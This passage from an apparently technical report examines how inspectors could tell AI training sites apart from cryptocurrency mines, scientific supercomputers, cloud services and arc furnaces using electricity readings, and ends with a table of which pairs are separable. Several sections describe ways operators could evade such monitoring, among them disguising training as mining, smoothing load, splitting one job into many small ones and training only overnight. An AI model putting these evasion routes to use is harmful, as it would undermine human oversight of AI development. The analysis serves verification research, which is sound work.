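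The drops come from the way Texas charges for its power lines. Large customers pay according to their draw in four 15-minute intervals, the grid's busiest in each month from June to September (Grid Status, *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*). These are called the "four coincident peaks", or 4CP. Majumder and colleagues calculate that a 500 MW mine running at full load in all four would owe about $30 million a year. The intervals total one hour, but ERCOT identifies them afterwards, so to avoid the charge a mine has to switch off on every afternoon that might contain one.

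In the 2022 data, the state's total load rose with the temperature on summer days (a correlation of 0.89), while the mines' load fell (−0.40). Between 3 and 7 p.m. in summer, the mines also drew less when electricity for that day had sold at a high price the day before (−0.42). The correlations for the mines are moderate, so a hot day or a high price only loosely predicts a cut in their load. The researchers found no short-term link between the mines' load and the price of Bitcoin.

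Mines have less reason to switch off outside summer. Butler's *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* reports that large flexible loads in Texas usually vary little during the day in those months, but may cut sharply when solar output fades and prices spike. The 4CP charge gives them no reason to make those cuts. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) concludes that the charge produces large cuts at summer peaks but not at these times of greatest strain. The summer cuts are large enough for ERCOT to plan around. An ERCOT official quoted in Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026) expected a little over 4,000 MW of reductions from "cryptos turning off and other things".

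To tell a mine from a training site, an inspector with slow data can compare the times of the site's deepest drops in load over a year with electricity prices and the state's peak hours. A mine's drops should cluster when prices are high or during peak hours, whereas a training job can crash at any hour. Hot afternoons are especially useful because a data centre that keeps computing needs more cooling, so its load tends to rise. Zahedi and colleagues report that ERCOT requires readings from large loads at least every ten seconds, which is more than fast enough for this comparison.

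This test will miss some mines. Majumder and colleagues cite ERCOT's finding that mines respond differently to the same conditions. A mine that never cuts its power draw looks like a smoothed training site. The incentive to cut could also weaken. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) reports that policymakers are reviewing whether flexible customers avoid too much of the grid's cost.

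Some data centres also cut their load voluntarily, along with miners, during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). Under a 2025 law, ERCOT can also disconnect certain large users in an emergency. A single cut during a grid emergency is therefore weak evidence of mining, but dozens of cuts on hot afternoons with no emergency are much stronger evidence.

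A mine's draw may also change from moment to moment if the owner sells services to the grid. *Physical and Economic Viability of Cryptocurrency Mining for Provision of Frequency Regulation* (Xie, 2023) describes mines as fast enough to help correct small imbalances between supply and demand. Texas allows mines to do this, according to *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022). The load of such a mine would follow the grid's irregular needs and lack the steady rhythm of training.

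### Sudden drops and false rhythms at mines

Cryptocurrency mines also drop off the grid when a fault lowers the voltage. Gravois's *Engaging with Large Loads* counts 24 such events in Texas since November 2023, all at mines and each involving 102 to 432 MW. Mining machines may stop when the voltage falls below about 75% of normal. ERCOT had not identified a traditional data centre that dropped its load this way.

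The difference is of limited use because a switch to batteries looks the same as a shutdown at the grid connection. NERC says that AI data centres commonly run their computing equipment without a UPS and restart from a checkpoint after an interruption, so a training site may stop just as a mine does. ERCOT (2025) found that in four of the 24 Texas events the fault had disconnected the line feeding the mines, which would have cut off any customer.

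A mine could set off a detector for training. The Texas mine described earlier had a 23 Hz oscillation that came from its power equipment. A meter that takes two instantaneous readings a second, without an anti-aliasing filter, would record a steady 23 Hz swing as one of about 1 Hz, in the middle of the range the tracker uses to detect training steps. An inspector who finds a rhythm with a slow meter should check it with a faster one before concluding anything about the computing.

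### Scientific supercomputing

Many scientific programs alternate between computing and communicating, as training does. In a weather model, each processor simulates its own patch of the atmosphere over a short period. It then exchanges values with the processors handling neighbouring patches, and all of them move on to the next period. If the exchange leaves the chips idle for long enough, the load dips once per cycle.

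The timing depends on the program. Many simulations complete several cycles a second, with pauses too short to affect a building's load much. Others stop every few seconds or minutes to combine results or write them to disk. A simulation that cycles about once a second on most of a site's chips would be very hard to tell from training.

All three classifiers that Kimpson and colleagues tested mistook a simulated non-AI program with this rhythm for AI training. Nobody seems to have measured how many real scientific programs have this rhythm.

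Longer observation may help distinguish a large training run from the work of a shared supercomputer. A shared supercomputer usually runs many jobs at once and limits how long each may last, often to a day or so. Its step frequencies should change as jobs finish and others start, while a large training run may stay near one frequency for weeks. This test could fail if a long climate simulation restarts repeatedly with the same settings, or if developers change the batch size during a training run.

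Knowing that a building houses a scientific supercomputer doesn't show whether its load is AI either, because these machines also do AI work, as Frontier did for Olmo 3.

### Ordinary cloud services

Websites, banking systems and company databases run on servers that respond to separate requests. The fluctuations in their power draw largely cancel out within seconds, leaving a slow rise and fall with the working day. NERC calls the power use of cloud data centres "relatively static". It also notes that many traditional data centres draw less than 30 MW, though large internet companies run much bigger ones.

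A recording in NERC's white paper shows how quickly the load at a training site can change. The company EdgeTunePower measured a 50 MW block of a 200 MW AI data centre as a training run began. At its fastest, the load changed at 1.9 times the reference power per second for about a quarter of a second. If the reference was the block's 50 MW, the load moved by about 24 MW in that time. A cloud site of the same size might take hours to change by that much unless something failed.

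Cloud services are much harder to tell from AI inference. The power draw of both follows a daily cycle and is smooth from one second to the next. Inference servers may draw more power per rack, but a meter at the grid connection doesn't record how many racks share the load. An inspector would need other evidence, such as the type of chips or how the building is cooled.

### Arc furnaces and other cyclic industry

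A steelworks' power draw can swing as much as an AI training site's, so Zahedi and colleagues are too broad in grouping traditional industry with cryptocurrency mining as steadier than data centres. An electric arc furnace melts scrap by passing a current through the air between electrodes and the metal. As the scrap shifts and collapses, the arc lengthens, shortens or goes out, and the furnace's draw can jump by tens of megawatts several times a second.

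Timing distinguishes a steel furnace from AI training. The furnace works in batches that typically take about an hour, with breaks to pour out the steel and load more scrap. Even infrequently sampled data should therefore show its power switching on and off many times a day. A training job would show this pattern only if it kept crashing. Within each batch, the furnace's power swings erratically, so its power spectrum is broad.

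Suppose a furnace's power draw has a standard deviation of 10 MW, with the variance spread evenly over frequencies from 0.1 to 10 Hz. A frequency bin 0.0625 Hz wide, as in the tracker, then contains 0.63 MW² of that variance. The 1 Hz wave of the 100,000-chip training site, with an amplitude of 15.5 MW, has a variance of 120 MW², about 190 times as much. So only the training site's spectrum would have a tall spike.

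Other machines are more regular. A rolling mill draws more power each time a slab passes through its rollers, and large presses and compressors can repeat a cycle for hours. A machine that repeats about once a second could trigger the tracker. Industrial sites are easy to recognize from outside, so this matters mainly when a data centre shares a meter or a substation with a factory.

### What the chip-level studies add

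Rahman and Tajdari's study of built-in chip counters included 185 runs of work unrelated to AI. Of these, 65 ran scientific programs, 36 mined cryptocurrency, 36 rendered images or processed video, and most of the rest were idle GPUs. The false-alarm rate of about 3% covers inference as well as these runs, so it isn't the error rate for mining or science alone.

If inspectors have no more data, an operator might be able to disguise one workload as the other. When the researchers disguised training as mining or as a common scientific calculation, a classifier trained without disguised examples recognized only 18–27% of it. After they retrained the classifier on other disguises, it recognized 99%. This is encouraging for inspectors who can keep updating their examples, but the examples in this test came from chips the researchers controlled.

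Gargiulo and Kulp also separated AI from other computing, including sorting, sparse-matrix arithmetic and Fourier transforms, which break a signal down by frequency. But each non-AI recording contained one operation repeated in a loop, whereas a real scientific program combines many operations and pauses to exchange data.

Neither study is evidence about whole facilities, for the reasons given earlier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also relied partly on memory use, which a power meter can't measure, to separate AI from other work. Their mining runs used GPUs, while large Bitcoin mines typically use chips built only for mining.

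### A 20 MW training job at a 100 MW site

Many data centres combine several uses. Suppose a site draws about 100 MW, of which one training job uses 20 MW and other computing and independent tenants use 80 MW. If the job's power drops by 30% during communication, the site's load swings by 6 MW, or about 6%. If the job runs one training step per second and spends 70% of each step at high power, the swing contains a 1 Hz wave with an amplitude of 3.1 MW and a standard deviation of 2.2 MW.

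Whether that wave stands out depends on how independently the other tenants' power draws vary. If each tenant's draw has a standard deviation of 20% of its average, the total fluctuation depends on how many tenants share the 80 MW.

| Other tenants | Standard deviation of their total draw |
|---|---|
| 8,000 using 10 kW each | 0.2 MW |
| 800 using 100 kW each | 0.6 MW |
| 80 using 1 MW each | 1.8 MW |
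| 8 using 10 MW each | 5.7 MW |

The 6 MW cycle would be obvious in a plot of fast readings if there were thousands of small tenants. Eight large tenants would make it hard to find by eye, but it could still appear in the spectrum. If their fluctuations were spread evenly from 0 to 4 Hz, each of the tracker's frequency bins would contain 0.5 MW² of background, and the training wave would add nearly ten times as much, 4.8 MW², to its bin. Ordinary variation in step length would spread the wave over neighbouring bins and roughly halve that ratio.

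Slow data, such as 15-minute averages, would show very little about the job. The job averages 18.2 MW, and the tenants' daily cycle could easily move the total by 10 MW. A crash lasting 150 seconds would lower one 15-minute average by less than 3 MW. Starting the job would raise the load by about 16 MW, but a large new tenant might do the same.

Kimpson and colleagues tested a similar case by reducing the main training run to 20% of the site's peak AI power. Their tracker still flagged every recording. However, they gave the freed power to eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, each half as large as the main run, and any of these could have triggered the tracker. In a separate test, a training run made up half of the load and unrelated work made up the rest. All three classifiers flagged every recording, which is better evidence that a training run's rhythm can be detected in a mixed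 load, though only in simulation.

### Cooling

Computing equipment uses 60–95% of a data centre's electricity, according to NERC, and cooling uses much of the rest. Cooling can make the computing load harder to distinguish in power readings taken infrequently. It uses more power on hot days and when the chips work harder, and a chiller switching on may look like a new job starting.

Cooling has much less effect on the training rhythm, because water and metal take time to warm up. Suppose a site's cooling uses a fifth as much power as its computers and takes about a minute to respond to a change in heat. If it responded instantly, it would add a 0.6 MW wave to the training job's 3.1 MW wave, but with the delay it adds less than 2 kW. A 1 MW chiller that switches on and off every ten minutes adds less than 4 kW at any frequency the tracker searches.

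Since cooling raises the total without enlarging the swing, an inspector should look for the swing in megawatts and not expect a fixed percentage.

### Several training jobs, and sites that change use

Two training jobs with different step frequencies produce two spikes in the spectrum. If step lengths vary by 10%, a spike at 1 Hz is about 0.06 Hz wide, so jobs at 0.8 and 1.1 Hz are easy to separate, but the spikes from jobs at 0.97 and 1 Hz merge. A longer recording would not separate them, because the width comes from the variation in step length.

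One job can produce several spikes, so there may be fewer jobs than spikes. A job that repeats at 0.5 Hz, for example, also produces a spike at 1 Hz, its second harmonic. One way to check whether two spikes are related is to wait for a slowdown. If one moves from 0.5 to 0.48 Hz while the other moves from 1 to 0.96 Hz, both probably come from the same job.

Many small jobs are much harder to detect than one large job. If ten independent 2 MW jobs replace the 20 MW job, each produces a wave a tenth as large, and each spike contains a hundredth of the original power. The site could do the same amount of training without producing a spike that stands out.

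Some operators may also switch their chips between tasks over the day, for example by answering users' requests until midnight and then training until 8 a.m. Training can fill the usual overnight dip in demand, so 15-minute data might show an almost flat load. Fast readings would show a regular fluctuation that starts at midnight and stops at 8 a.m. An inspector should analyse short recordings separately, because a single spectrum for the whole day would reduce the spike from this fluctuation to a third of its height.

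Hours of inference, like any long period without training, also delay the day-long test's alarm. If the test starts at 8 a.m., it would take about an hour to flag even an obvious training run that begins at midnight.

A mine can't change over in this way, because chips built only for mining can't train a model. But a campus may have both kinds of machine, and the inspector can then make use of the mine's cuts in power draw. If a 100 MW load falls to 22 MW on a hot afternoon, the remaining load is probably not the mine, and any training rhythm in it will be a much larger share of the total.

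### Which pairs can be separated

In the table, slow data means either readings taken every few seconds or 15-minute averages, and fast data means at least two readings a second. Unless stated otherwise, the entries assume that nobody is hiding or smoothing the load.

| Pair | Separable? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and a mine that responds to prices | With slow data, over a summer or longer | Hourly metered load from Texas mines; strong for mines as a group, weaker for any one site |
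| Training and ordinary cloud services | Usually with slow data, from the daily cycle | NERC's descriptions; a shared training site may also have a daily cycle |
| Training and inference for users | Often with slow data, from the daily cycle; more reliably with fast data | Simulations; no labelled facility recordings |
| Training and an arc furnace | With slow data, from the hourly batches | The way furnaces work; no direct comparison |
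| Training and a mine with a constant draw | Only with fast data | NERC's description of mining and the lack of a shared step |
| Training and batch inference | Only with fast data, unless the servers run in step | Simulation |
| One training job among many independent tenants | Only with fast data | The worked example and simulated mixed loads |
| Training and a scientific program with the same cycle | Not by power alone | Simulation; nobody has measured how common such programs are |
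| Ordinary cloud services and inference for users | Not by power alone | Both have a daily cycle and no shared rhythm |
| Fully smoothed training and a mine with a constant draw | Not at the grid connection | Both loads are flat; a meter between the storage and the chips could separate them |
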